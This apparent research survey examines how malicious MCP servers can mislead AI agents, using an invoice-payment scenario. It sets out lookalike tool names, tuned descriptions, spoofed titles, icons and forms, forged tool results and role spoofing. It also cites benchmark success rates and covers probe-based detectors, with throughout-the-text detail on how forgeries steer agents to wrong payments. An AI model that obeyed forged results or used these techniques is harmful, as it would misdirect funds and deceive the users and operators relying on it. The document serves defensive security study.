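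A rival tool also needs little tuning to get some of the calls. In the most basic version of the method, where the small model only rephrased the description, the agent chose the malicious tool 40% of the time. Two tools that do the same job will split the calls, and tuning changes each tool's share. Listing several copies of the malicious tool increases its share further. With three malicious copies, TSA's success rate on TSABench rose from 88.65% to 95.03%, while with three genuine alternatives it fell only to 75.88%. Unrelated tools also reduce the attack's success slightly, but it still succeeded 80.14% of the time with 20 tools instead of ten.

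The exact success rates reported for this kind of attack are somewhat uncertain. When Dai and colleagues repeated an experiment from the GAPMA paper, GPT-4o chose a malicious clock tool 90% of the time, whereas the original paper reported 0% for a GPT model.

### Titles, icons and approval dialogs

Users see different labels, the display titles and icons that servers add to their tool definitions. MCP doesn't require titles to be unique, and the character limits on names don't apply to them. The converter could title its lookup "Supplier Register". If the host shows titles instead of names, the user never sees the host's prefix.

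Icons can belong to a tool or to a whole server. The Model Context Protocol requires hosts to treat icons as untrusted, fetch them without sending credentials, check that the file is an image and verify that its address has the same origin as the server. These rules protect the host from malicious files and the user from tracking. They don't stop the converter's operator from copying the register's icon and serving it from the converter's own address, or embedding it in the definition.

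The specification recommends that hosts ask for confirmation, show the inputs, make clear which tools the model can use, and indicate when it calls one. None of these recommendations covers naming the server in the approval dialog, though some hosts do so anyway. In an example from Dai and colleagues, the coding agent Cline shows the server's name, the tool's name and the full description before each call. An attentive user could spot the blunt order to choose the tool in that example's description, but TSA's descriptions contain no such order.

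In the invoice example, even a good approval dialog may appear too late. Many companies would let a lookup run without asking, since it changes nothing, and require approval only for the payment. The payment dialog would name the real payment tool and correctly show €1,900 and an account ending in 9082. The user would also need to know where the account number came from, but the dialog wouldn't show that because it isn't one of the payment tool's inputs.

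### When a server asks the user directly

A server can also send the user a question while handling a call, which MCP calls elicitation. The host displays the question, then repeats the call with the user's answer attached. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) states that hosts "MUST" make clear which server sent the question and "MUST" let the user decline or cancel. The June 2025 revision from Model Context Protocol (2025) only recommended this.

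The question can be a short form with text boxes, numbers and choices. The server writes the message above the form and can set default values, which a host that supports defaults should fill in for the user. So the converter could interrupt the conversion to ask the user to confirm the supplier's bank details, with the request worded as a routine check by the register and the account ending in 9082 already in the box. The rules forbid servers from using forms to collect passwords or payment credentials. A supplier's account number probably falls outside that ban, since it doesn't authorise anything, and a dishonest server would ignore the ban anyway. If the user clicks accept, the converter can truthfully report in its result that the user has confirmed the account.

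For sensitive matters, the server sends a web address instead, and the user finishes the task in a browser. The host must show the complete address and get the user's consent before it opens the page. It should also highlight the domain and warn about suspicious characters in it. A domain is better evidence than a title or an icon because the converter's operator can't serve pages from the register's domain, but it helps only users who know the right domain.

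The rule about showing which server is asking doesn't specify where the host should get the server's name. The obvious candidate is `serverInfo`, which the server reports about itself and which is meant for display, not for security decisions. But a user who reads "Supplier Register" above a form and types in an answer is making a security decision based on the displayed name. A host could therefore use the field as intended, claim to have shown who was asking, and still mislead the user. It is safer to show the name that the company gave the connection in the host's settings, with the server's address beside it.

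### Interfaces that the server draws

Some servers now supply interactive panels, such as charts or booking forms, that appear within the conversation. *MCP Apps* (Salomon, Yosef and Chafik, 2025) proposed the extension that supports these panels, which now has final status. A server declares its panels in advance as web pages, and a tool's definition points to the panel for that tool. The host displays the page in a sandboxed frame and can log every message it exchanges with the page.

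According to Model Context Protocol, a page in such a frame can't reach the surrounding application or steal its cookies, so a host can display one without fully trusting its author. This protects the host's own code but doesn't limit what the page depicts. The converter could draw the register's logo, a green tick and an account number in the frame, or even something that resembles the host's own approval dialog. Clicking a false "approve" button wouldn't by itself approve anything in the host, but the user might then approve the real dialog without checking it, thinking it was a repeat.

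Servers declare their pages in advance, so a host can inspect them before showing them. Salomon and colleagues chose this design partly for that reason, over an earlier one in which pages arrived inside tool results. But the page is separate from the data that fills it. A reviewer might see a harmless-looking template with a heading and two blank fields, and the converter would later supply the words "Supplier Register" and the number in a tool result.

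Only the area around the frame can show the panel's true origin. According to MCP Apps' *Design Guidelines*, a typical host adds a title bar with the app's name and a line identifying the connector or server behind it. The name comes from the tool's or server's metadata, so the converter supplies it. The line about the connector could be reliable if the host takes it from its own settings. The guidelines also ask developers to make an app "read as a continuation of the chat", which makes the product smoother but makes it harder for users to notice that the panel comes from someone other than the host.

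A panel can also request that the host call tools, including those of other servers. Under the extension, hosts can require the user's approval for such calls but don't have to. If the converter's panel requested a payment, the approval dialog would need to name both the payment tool that will run and the converter that requested the call.

### How far a host-chosen prefix helps

A prefix from the host's settings prevents the name collision. The converter can no longer receive a call that the model addressed to the register, whatever the converter names its tools and however often it changes its list. The prefix also takes little effort to add and doesn't require the server's cooperation. The remaining risks depend on details of the implementation and on how the model and the user read the names.

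Two tools can still end up with the same name, depending on how the host joins server names and tool names. Suppose the company names its register `acme_register` in the settings, an outside supplier's server is called `acme`, and the host joins names with one underscore. If the outside server offers a tool called `register_find_supplier`, the host names it `acme_register_find_supplier`, the same name it gives the register's own `find_supplier`. A separator that can't occur in tool names would prevent this. The early proposal on name formats allowed a forward slash, but the current rules don't, and every punctuation mark they permit can also appear in a server's tool names. A host should therefore also check the finished list for duplicates, or use fixed-length prefixes.

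The prefix can also mislead when a vendor has chosen the server's name. This can happen when an administrator copies a settings entry from the vendor's installation guide. If the name in that entry is `supplier-register-official`, the host will attach it to every tool the vendor offers. Short names that describe a server's job in the company, such as `register` and `converter`, are harder to abuse, but someone has to enter them manually.

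Shortening a tool's name causes a similar loss. MCP allows names of up to 128 characters before the host adds a prefix, which is more than some model providers accept and many screens can show. If a dialog cuts off the beginning of a long name, it removes the prefix and keeps the part the server wrote. If it cuts off the end, two tools from the same server may look identical. Some interfaces drop the prefix on purpose because it looks technical. When space is short, the host can show the server's name in a separate field so that a long tool name can't push it off the screen.

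The model can still call `converter_find_supplier` despite its prefix. The tool's description may fit the request better. Or the converter may have named its tool `register_find_supplier`, which becomes `converter_register_find_supplier` with the prefix, and the model may give more weight to the second word than to the first. Dai and colleagues report no test with host-chosen prefixes or with instructions about which server to trust, so it is unclear how far either would lower their success rates. The company can make its rule easier to follow by using the exact prefix instead of "the supplier register".

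The company can also take the choice away from the model. It installed the converter to convert documents, so the host can accept only `convert_document` from that server. This blocks the copied name, the lookalike and the tuned description, but the company must update the list of accepted tools whenever the converter gains a useful new one. It doesn't help when two servers legitimately do the same job, such as two registers for different countries. The host also checks only the tool's name, so the converter can still rewrite the description of `convert_document`.

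## Imitating a trusted tool's result inside another result

Suppose the company's host adds a prefix to every tool name and accepts only `convert_document` from the converter, so every supplier lookup goes to the register. The converter still controls all the text it returns, and that text can include a passage that looks like an answer from the register.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, classify prompt injections (text that an attacker plants in data so that a model obeys it) by how the attacker builds the text. Their structural spoofing class covers text whose format suggests that it came from a more authoritative channel, and it has a separate entry for counterfeit tool results. They also summarise how several AI vendors rank the channels a model reads. Tool outputs are in the lowest tier, along with web pages and uploaded files, and the ranking doesn't distinguish one tool from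 another. A model that followed the ranking perfectly would refuse orders from both the converter and the register, but it would have no reason to prefer the register's account number. Only the company's own rule provides that reason, and a forged answer appears to satisfy the rule.

### From the converter's answer to the wrong payment

1. The user asks the agent to pay a scanned invoice. The model calls `converter_convert_document`, and the host forwards the call to the converter.
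2. The converter sends back one result. It opens with the true text of the invoice, including the supplier's name and the total of €1,900. Below that is a passage that resembles the register's answer to a lookup of this supplier, with an account number ending in 9082.
3. The host records the connection the result arrived on and the call it answers. This record is correct, since the whole result came from the converter, including the account number.
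4. The host adds the text to the model's context. From this point on, the correct record no longer helps the model, which has to work out from the text where each part came from.
5. The model takes the passage for an answer from the register. It seems to have the account number already, so it never calls the register and never sees the number ending in 4417.
6. The model calls the payment tool with €1,900 and the account ending in 9082. The host asks the user to confirm. The user sees the right total and approves.

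The host's record covers the whole result, but the model has to assess a single number inside it. Even if the host also wrote "converter" above the text, the model would still have to apply that label to every line until the real end of the result, including lines that appear to belong to another result.

The order of the work favours the attacker. The model usually needs the supplier's name from the invoice before it can query the register, so the converter returns its result first. If the model still queried the register, it would have two different account numbers and good reason to stop. The attacker therefore wants the model to believe the lookup is already done.

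There is some evidence that models don't recheck plausible values. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, gave nine models tasks in which an earlier tool call contained a wrong argument value. The agents tended to accept the response and carry on. Task completion fell by 2.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 23.3 points for a small open model, which was the worst affected. These models are old, and the errors imitated a model's own mistakes, not an attack.

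The forgery leaves evidence in the host's log, which records calls to the converter and the payment tool but none to the register. The model's context also lacks a call to the register, which a model could detect by checking its earlier calls.

Anyone who can send the company an invoice could try this attack without running the converter. A dishonest supplier, for example, could print the forged passage on the invoice, and a converter working as intended would transcribe it. The host would record the same origin as before, and the model would receive the same text.

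### Forms of forged results

The most direct forgery imitates the boundary between two results. The passage contains text that looks like the end of the converter's answer followed by the start of the register's. Without access to the real special tokens, the converter has to use ordinary text that resembles them or the headings a particular host adds. An attacker who doesn't know the company's host has to guess the layout.

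Damianakis and Psounis list false boundaries as a technique of their own, alongside fabricated dialogue. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that a forged history of calls and results inside a single field worked against GPT-5, but only for one coding sample, which is too little to suggest a success rate. (Experiments on role spoofing measure more directly how models react to imitated message formats.)

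A forger can also leave out the boundary and copy only the register's data format. If the register always returns the same fields in the same order, with its own style of record number, any text with those features will look like a register record wherever it appears. This kind of forgery is hard to distinguish from honest output. Many invoices carry an account number, and a good converter may well report it accurately in a field called `account_number`. The output becomes a forgery when the surrounding fields make that number look like the one the company has on file.

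In a third form, the converter keeps its own name and claims to have checked the supplier against the register. It might report the register's supposed answer or just say that the account passed verification. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a dataset of attacks from a public prompt-injection challenge, includes many claims of this type, such as false summaries, review verdicts and approval stamps. In some attacks, a false recap misstates a contact's usual email address, and later text relies on the wrong one. The same trick would work on a supplier's usual account.

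The claim can also appear to come from the host, the software running the agent. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests planted text written to look like a note from the host, with a component name and a trace number. The note states that the host has already worked out what the user really wants. For the invoice, a similar note could state that the host had matched the supplier to its record. This would be a bigger lie than imitating the register, because the host tells the model about all the tools.

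A false claim is harder to spot next to accurate data. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a server returns the real contents of a system log and adds a final line saying that any security problems in the log have already been resolved. Someone who compared the log entries with the original file would find no changes, so they would have to notice that the final line wasn't part of the log.

In the company's case, any claim by the converter to have checked with the register must be false, because the converter has no connection to the register. The company could say so in the agent's instructions and tell the model to ignore any server that claims to pass on another's answer. The instruction would be easy to add, but the model would still have to recognise the claim, and the instruction would be wrong for a gateway that really does relay answers.

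The converter can use its tool description to prepare the model for any of these forgeries. Suppose the description of `convert_document` states that results include the supplier's current record from the company register. The model reads this before the job begins, so the forged record matches the description when it arrives, and the model has a reason to skip a separate lookup. Neither part looks especially suspicious alone, because the description only lists a convenient feature, with no instructions to the model, and the result contains only data.

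### Descriptions that affect other tools

Some tool descriptions also change how the model uses tools on other servers. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026) describes a logging tool whose description contains a claim to the highest priority of any server and an instruction to run it before the other servers' tools. The logger collects the user's prompts and the names and descriptions of the tools the agent uses. In a vulnerable client, the model accepts the claim and calls the logger first. A secure client ignores priority claims in descriptions and asks the user before allowing the logging.

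Zhao and colleagues give an example that would be more useful to a forger. A malicious tool presents itself as a security check that the model must call after any other tool, passing along that tool's output. In the invoice example, the model would then send the register's real answers to the converter, and after one call the converter's operator would have a genuine answer to copy.

The converter could also return a changed version of what it received. For example, the register returns a number ending in 4417, the model passes it on for checking, and the "checked" record comes back with a number ending in 9082. The host's records for both results are correct, and the real number is still in the context. The attack works if the model treats the later number as the register's own result, officially corrected. The company's list of accepted tools would block a separate checking tool, but the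 description of `convert_document` could still instruct the model to include the register's result as an extra input.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested a similar attack in *MCPSecBench*. Their prompt told the model to call a genuine verification tool and then a second tool, which altered the verified output. The attack succeeded in 8 of 15 runs on OpenAI's platform with GPT-4.1, 3 of 15 on Claude Desktop with Claude Opus 4.5, and 1 of 15 on Cursor. Yang and colleagues attribute Cursor's low figure to its limits on calling several tools in a row, not to better detection. Because the prompt asked for the second call, the test doesn't show how often a tool description alone would get the model to make it.

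They also repeated the test with two existing defences. On OpenAI's platform, one reduced the attack's successes to 2 in 15. With the other, which has a second model judge each tool call, successes rose from 8 to 13. With so few runs, the rise may be chance, but there is no sign that this defence helped.

### When a trusted tool carries an outsider's text

A trusted tool can also return text that an outsider wrote, such as a supplier's own note in the register. Suppose a dishonest supplier writes in its note that its bank account has changed to the one ending in 9082. The host correctly labels the result as coming from the register, so the model follows the company's rule and pays the new account. The company trusts the register because its staff check the account field, but nobody checks the notes.

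The host's label on a forged result is correct and would expose the attack if the model applied it to every line. The label doesn't prevent the attack in the supplier's note, because applying it correctly causes the wrong payment. The company has to decide which of the register's fields to trust, or keep the notes out of the results that the agent reads.

The two can also occur together. The note might imitate a complete register record, with a different supplier's name and a false account number. Both the server and the format would look right. Only the boundary of the note field would separate the forged record from the real one, and the model may not see that boundary clearly once the host has converted the result to plain text.

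*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in which a legitimate tool retrieves data containing planted instructions. The attack succeeded 20% of the time on average across ten models. Five of the models never followed the instructions, while DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in 75% of cases. All the rates are multiples of 5%, so each model was probably tested on only about 20 cases.

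In a similar test by Yang and colleagues, the model read a file containing a hidden command. The attack succeeded in 33.3% of runs on Claude Desktop, 26.7% on Cursor and none on OpenAI's platform. The hosts rarely refused the command. Most failed attempts ended in an error, such as a wrong file path, after the host tried to carry it out, so OpenAI's 0% doesn't show that it resisted the attack. Both tests planted commands rather than false information, and a model that ignores a command in a supplier's note might still believe a false account number there.

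### Benchmarks of malicious servers

Several test suites measure how agents handle malicious MCP servers, but none of their attack categories tests the forgery in the invoice example separately. Such a test would need a connected trusted tool, a less trusted server that returns a result containing a false answer attributed to that tool, and a count of how often the model acts on the false answer. Many of the headline figures come from tests of poisoned tool descriptions instead. Zhang and colleagues point out that MCPTox, one of the earlier benchmarks, tests only instructions injected through descriptions.

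Zhao and colleagues built twelve malicious servers, one for each of their attack categories. They tested the servers on Claude Desktop, Cursor and the open-source host fast-agent, using GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran each attack 15 times on each combination of host and model they tested. The server with malicious tool output succeeded every time. But they tested each server individually. The result shows that hosts and models pass on harmful output, but it doesn't show that they mistake where the output came from.

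Zhang and colleagues built 2,000 cases from 65 user tasks, 25 servers and 12 attack types, using working tools instead of simulated ones. The average attack success rate was 40.35%, with rates ranging from 19.74% for Llama 3.1 8B to 60.94% for DeepSeek-V3.1. Yang and colleagues ran 17 attacks, 15 times each, on the three platforms mentioned above. Server-side attacks succeeded more than 75% of the time on every platform.

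*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 245 cases in areas such as web search and financial analysis, each with one of 20 attack types. Overall attack success ranged from 29.80% for Qwen3-235B to 48.16% for o4-mini. Zong and colleagues created two of the attack types, data tampering and identity spoofing, by modifying the host, although both sound like forged tool results. An attacker who controls the host can change any result or label directly, so success with these two types is weak evidence of what a malicious server can do.

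The categories closest to this section compare as follows:

| Benchmark | Category | What the attack does | Success rate | Impersonation of another tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Tool output | A tool returns harmful text under its own name | 100% | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Tool shadowing | A second tool alters a genuine tool's verified output | 6.7–53.3% | Partly, if the model takes the altered output for the genuine tool's |
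| Yang and colleagues | Name squatting | A tool or server uses a name close to a trusted one | 100% | Yes, but through the name |
| Yang and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection | A file contains a planted command | 0–33.3% | No, a tool carries an outsider's text |
| Zhang and colleagues | User impersonation | A tool result poses as a message from the user | 45.69% | No, it impersonates the user |
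| Zhang and colleagues | False error | A tool demands a harmful step before it will work | 39.21% | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool transfer | A tool claims that another tool has replaced it | 53.75%, combined with a request for excess data | No, but it misleads the model about which tool to use |
| Zhang and colleagues | Retrieval injection | An honest tool returns planted instructions | 20% | No, a tool carries an outsider's text |
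| Zong and colleagues | All host-side attacks, including data tampering | A modified host changes requests, outputs or identities | 81.94% | No, the attacker controls the host |

A model that resists one kind of impersonation may still be vulnerable to forged results. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5 followed a tool posing as the user in only 0.33% of cases and obeyed a false error in 1.31%, but the tool-transfer attack, which sent it to a replacement tool that asked for unnecessary data, succeeded 75% of the time. When a tool asked for such data directly, GPT-5 supplied it in 98.75% of cases, so getting it to follow the redirection was probably the harder part of the attack.

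The user imitation was crude, since the text stated that it came from the user and gave the model a new, unrelated task. A notice that one tool has replaced another looks more like ordinary technical information. A forged register answer resembles the notice more, because it gives no order and supplies a value the model was about to look up. GPT-5's resistance to planted orders may therefore offer little protection against it. However, the company's agent has a rule about the register, which could make it more careful than the agents in these tests.

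The host also affects the outcome. Zhao and colleagues found that misleading tool descriptions always worked on GPT-4o in fast-agent but never in Cursor. Using Cursor's system prompt in fast-agent cut the success rate from 100% to 6.7%. They saw a similar gap for misleading text in resources, which are files and other data that a server offers to the host. It misled Claude Sonnet 4 every time in Claude Desktop, which passes resources on as text files, but only 13.3% of the time in fast-agent, which puts them directly into the user's input. A company therefore can't rely on a published rate for its model if it runs that model in a different host.

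Safety instructions don't help in every case. Zong and colleagues added a short safety prompt to the user's requests, and the overall attack success rate fell only from 39.88% to 38.65%. Attacks that used tools with names similar to trusted ones succeeded 9.36 percentage points more often with the prompt than without it.

Scanning a server before installation is unlikely to catch forged results either. Zhao and colleagues generated 120 malicious servers, ten in each of 12 categories, and ran two popular scanners on them. One scanner, which uses a language model to read the code, caught two of the ten servers with malicious tool output. The other flagged only four of the 120, all for their tool descriptions. Both scanners examined servers that people had installed locally or could download, and they would have even less to inspect if a converter ran on an outside firm's machines.

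Results also vary greatly between studies that draw on the same benchmark. *MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models against 76 malicious servers from six attack sets, including MCPSecBench and MCP-SafetyBench. Without a defence, the agents resisted only 10.05% of attacks on average. On the cases from MCP-SafetyBench, attacks on Qwen3-235B succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 29.80% in the original study. The choice of cases probably explains much of this gap, though the agent software and the scoring may also have differed.

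## Why models infer trust from labels and style

Special tokens mark where the converter's result begins and ends in the context. The converter can't produce these tokens, and if its text contains an imitation of one, the provider's software splits the imitation into ordinary tokens. A model can tell who sent a passage by finding the last real special token before it and reading the role written next to that token.

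Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can work out who sent a piece of text using only two layers, with one attention head in each. Yet they made every large model they tested misjudge who had sent text inside a tool result.

Most experiments on this failure use a tool result made to look like a user message. They show which cues a forger can exploit, but they don't directly measure whether a model would mistake the converter's text for the register's.

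### Role confusion

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models infer who is speaking mainly from the style of a text, even when the markers around the text contradict it. They call this mistake role confusion. To measure it, they built simple classifiers, called probes, that predict a token's role from the model's activations (the numbers the network computes for each token).

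Ordinary conversations would be poor training data for such a probe. User messages carry the user role and also sound like user messages, so a probe could learn either signal. Ye and colleagues separated the two as follows:

1. They collected passages of plain web text that contained no instructions.
2. They wrapped each passage in the markers of five roles in turn: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output.
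3. They trained a linear classifier to predict the role from the activations. Since the text was the same under all five roles, the classifier could learn only what the markers changed.

They then applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The probe classified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85% with the correct markers and 83% without any markers. When they wrapped the whole conversation in the markers of a single user message, the probability was again 85%, with only 2% for the user role. The probe had learned only from markers but responded to style, so the network seems to represent both with the same internal signal.

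In a larger test with 200 real conversations and four open-weight models, Ye and colleagues put user messages inside tool markers. The probes still gave those messages an average probability of 76–88% of coming from the user, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool.

A probe reading doesn't prove that the confusion affects what a model does. Models act on the conclusions of their own reasoning without much further checking, so Ye and colleagues tested whether forged reasoning would have the same effect. They had a second model write a justification for a harmful request, imitating the target model's reasoning style, and appended it to the request in the user's message. They tried this with 313 harmful requests on six OpenAI models. The requests alone succeeded at most 4% of the time. With the forged reasoning, 60% succeeded on average. The success rate was 17–52% for the three GPT-5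 models and over 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models.

Forgeries with absurd justifications, such as the colour of the user's shirt, worked 60% of the time, almost as often as those with plausible ones (63%). Style mattered much more than the quality of the argument. When another model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument but dropping the target's mannerisms, success fell from 61% to 10%.

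Forged reasoning also worked through a tool result. An agent had to summarise a web page that hid a fake user command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of attempts, except on gpt-oss-20b, where it succeeded in 26%. With forged reasoning added, every model tested uploaded the file in 56–70% of attempts.

Probe readings taken before the model began its response predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues grouped 626 forged-reasoning attempts by how strongly the probe classified the forged text as the model's own reasoning. Attempts in the lowest-scoring group succeeded 9% of the time, compared with 90% in the highest. For fake user commands, they kept the command fixed and varied only the text around it, using 212 templates. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% in the group the probe rated least like user text to 70% in the group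 it rated most like user text.

Only 24% of those templates explicitly stated that the command came from the user, but they made up the entire top 5% by probe reading. A statement of origin, which anyone can type, therefore shifted the internal signal in the same direction as a real marker. The converter's output could include a similar statement naming the register as its source. But the probes had a single category for all tools, so they don't show whether naming a particular tool has the same effect.

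Ye and colleagues also found that the probe identified system text less strongly the further it was from the start of the context, and that inserting real system markers made no difference. If that holds for the company's model, a rule about account numbers may influence the model less at the end of a long set of instructions than at the beginning. However, the probes covered only four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the GPT-5 models in the attack tests are more than a year old.

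### Forged user messages inside tool results

In role spoofing, an attacker writes text in one role so that a model mistakes it for text in another. Edelman and colleagues wrote a tool result that imitated the wording of a user's request and included typed copies of the special tokens that would surround a real request.

They first used AgentDojo, a public test environment in which agents do everyday tasks while an attacker plants text in their tool results. For each model, they drew over a hundred random pairs of tasks from its workspace group, one for the user and one for the attacker. A model might refuse some of the attacker's tasks no matter who asked, so they measured two rates:

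- In the control condition, the user asked for the ordinary task and, once the agent had finished it, asked for the attacker's task as well.
- In the injection condition, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and a tool result contained the attacker's task as a forged user message.

Dividing the second rate by the first shows how much of the real user's authority the forged user had.

| Model | Control | Injection | Injection-to-control ratio |
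|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Edelman and colleagues doubt that Opus 5 obeys a forged user more than a real one, since 100% is within the result's margin of error. The control rates are low partly because some of AgentDojo's attacker tasks are openly malicious. In one, the agent has to email a security code to another address and then delete the sent message.

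They therefore built a simpler test that drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so that the attacker's task would seem no more unusual than the user's. Each of the 24 tasks required the agent to read one tool result and then take one action. The settings included email, calendars and bank accounts, and one of the more harmful tasks was to wire an invoice total to an outside account. The attack succeeded every time on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, 98.8% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and 98.5% on Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its success rate was substantially lower only on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%, and that model's AgentDojo ratio suggests that its resistance doesn't extend to other settings.

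In the main tests, Edelman and colleagues inserted the attacker's text unescaped, an advantage that some hosts would remove. AgentDojo normally escapes the text in tool results, which means it rewrites characters such as line breaks in a coded form. When the researchers later repeated the AgentDojo test with the default format restored, the attack still worked on GPT-5.4, at a ratio of 86.6%, but not on Opus 5. With results in JSON, another common data format, and with line breaks and quotation marks escaped, the ratios were 82.6% for GPT-5.4 and 83.6% for Opus 5. Escaping helps somewhat, but an attacker who knows the format can adapt. A host that passes a server's `content` to the model as plain text is probably closer to the main test, and one that converts the whole result object to text is closer to the JSON version.

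The forged sender was always the user, not another tool, but the AgentDojo forgery did contain a fabricated tool result. A tool result, such as the converter's, ends with a real special token, so the fake conversation had to end with an invented tool call and its output to match that token. The models that obeyed the fake user did so with the invented output in their context, so the fabrication evidently didn't stop them. This is far from showing that they would act on an account number in such an output.

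### Cues from content and cues from structure

To test whether models are fooled by a forgery's labels or its style, Edelman and colleagues asked them whether a given snippet had come from a tool, rather than asking them to act. In one version, they merged several genuine messages into one, so that a passage in the middle had the style of one role but the markers of another. In the other, they filled all the messages with random web text, which gave no hint of the sender, and added fake markers.

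Different models failed in different ways. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but fake markers did. GPT-5.4 was more vulnerable to misleading content. Some newer models seem to rely more on structure without checking whether it is real, which qualifies Ye and colleagues' account that style dominates. The results also depended on how the question was worded, so it is uncertain exactly how much any one model relies on content and how much on markers.

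The two-layer network from their proof helps explain why ordinary training doesn't correct this. Every token *x* gets a content score, log(*Dᵤ*(*x*)/*Dₜ*(*x*)), where *Dᵤ* and *Dₜ* are its frequencies in user messages and tool messages. The score is positive for words that users favour. The first layer averages these scores over neighbouring tokens into a summary *C*. The second layer combines *C* with a value *r*, which is +1 at the word "user", −1 at the word "tool" and 0 elsewhere:

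*z* = Σ α · [(1 − *w*) · *C* + *w* · *r*]

The sum runs over earlier positions, and the attention weights α determine which of them count. The network assigns the user role if *z* is positive and the tool role if it is negative. The setting *w* determines how far it relies on role words instead of content. Another setting, η, affects α and determines how far the network accepts a fake marker as the start of a message. These settings, with suitable attention weights, produce three rules:

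| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Fake markers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content (*w* = 0) | Correct | Fooled | Correct | Fooled |
| Read the role after any marker (*w* = 1, η = 1) | Correct | Correct | Fooled | Fooled |
| Read the role after real markers only (*w* = 1, η = 0) | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

The content rule is only correct with high probability, since a user may happen to write like a tool. If the training conversations contain no fake markers, changing η doesn't change the network's computations, so training on them doesn't favor the third rule over the second. Edelman and colleagues don't prove that real training produces either rule.

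They also trained small networks, at first mostly on text without markers, then on clean conversations with special tokens, and finally on conversations in which some tool messages had user-like content and some user messages had tool-like content. Before the final stage, misleading content fooled the networks but fake markers didn't, and afterward the reverse was true. Forgeries that combined both worked throughout, though slightly less well at the end. The attention patterns fit this account, shifting from nearby content to the latest role word, whether the marker before that word was real or fake.

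A full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, showed a similar pattern. Both kinds of forgery completely fooled it, so Edelman and colleagues fine-tuned one copy against each kind. The copy trained on misleading content correctly answered all new examples of that kind, but only 36.2% of examples with unfamiliar fake markers and none with imitations of Qwen's own markers. The copy trained on fake markers got every fake-marker example right and every misleading-content example wrong. Ye and colleagues had argued that models resist injections mostly by recognising known attacks, and this result also suggests that. A provider could train on both kinds at once, but there might be other kinds it hadn't thought of.

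### A detector built on role probes

The software that runs a model has access to the true role of every token. If a probe can detect which role the model has assigned to a token, any mismatch between the two roles reveals a successful forgery, so a detector doesn't need a list of known attacks.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model who had sent each passage. This caught every injection on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, but it was slow, and detection fell to 25% on Qwen and 0% on Gemma when the attacker added an instruction to attribute everything to the tool.

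Their second detector was a linear probe on activations from all layers of the model, trained to separate tool text from other text. They trained it on artificial conversations whose messages consisted of random tokens, so the probe could learn only from the message structure. The detector flags a tool result if any token in it scores too high as non-tool text, so an attacker can't hide a forgery by padding it with harmless material. In their tests, the probes caught more than 99% of injections with no false alarms. The probes outperformed classifiers trained on actual injections and still worked when the added instruction was present.

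Those tests counted only injections that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. This is reasonable for evaluating a detector of successful forgeries, but the results slightly overstate how well the method would work as a general screen. The method also requires access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a model through a provider's API can't add it on its own.

A more basic problem for the invoice agent is that the probe checks whether text inside a tool result looks like something other than tool output, and a forged register record is tool output and looks like it. In an example that Edelman and colleagues plot token by token, the probe responds to the forged user and assistant messages inside a tool result but not to the forged tool messages beside them. For the same reason, it probably wouldn't respond to the account ending in 9082.

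### Position, role and label

A message from the company's administrator usually comes first in the context, carries the system role and reads like a policy. Any of these features could be why a model obeys it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) separated these possible causes. They wrote 1,080 scenarios with up to five conflicting instructions each, such as five different ways of capitalising the names in a file. They kept the wording fixed and changed only how each instruction reached the model.

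The instructions came from five sources: the operator, a configuration file, the user, a tool result and a saved memory note. Code, rather than another model, checked which instruction each reply followed. Laddha and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. They ran most of the models both with and without step-by-step thinking, which gave 26 configurations and almost 1.9 million replies. The percentages below exclude replies that followed none of the competing instructions.

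Position had a large effect on which of two conflicting lines models followed. They followed the first in 72–95% of replies when both lines shared one message, but in only 23–63% when the lines arrived in separate messages. When the lines came from the user, a tool or memory, Qwen 3 followed the later one 69–89% of the time, while gpt-oss followed each about equally often.

Qwen 3 followed an operator instruction placed first, in the system message, in only 6–17% of its conflicts with later lines, and Qwen 3.5 did so in 12–42%. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank system instructions highest, followed it in 63% and 76%. User instructions are usually supposed to outrank tool instructions, but Qwen3-14B without thinking followed the user's instruction over the tool's in only 53% of replies.

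Laddha and colleagues then put the operator's instruction in a user message as ordinary text, below a line stating that it was the operator's policy. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, models followed the policy more often in this form than when it was in the real system message. This was true in all 26 configurations, with differences of 6 to 49 percentage points.

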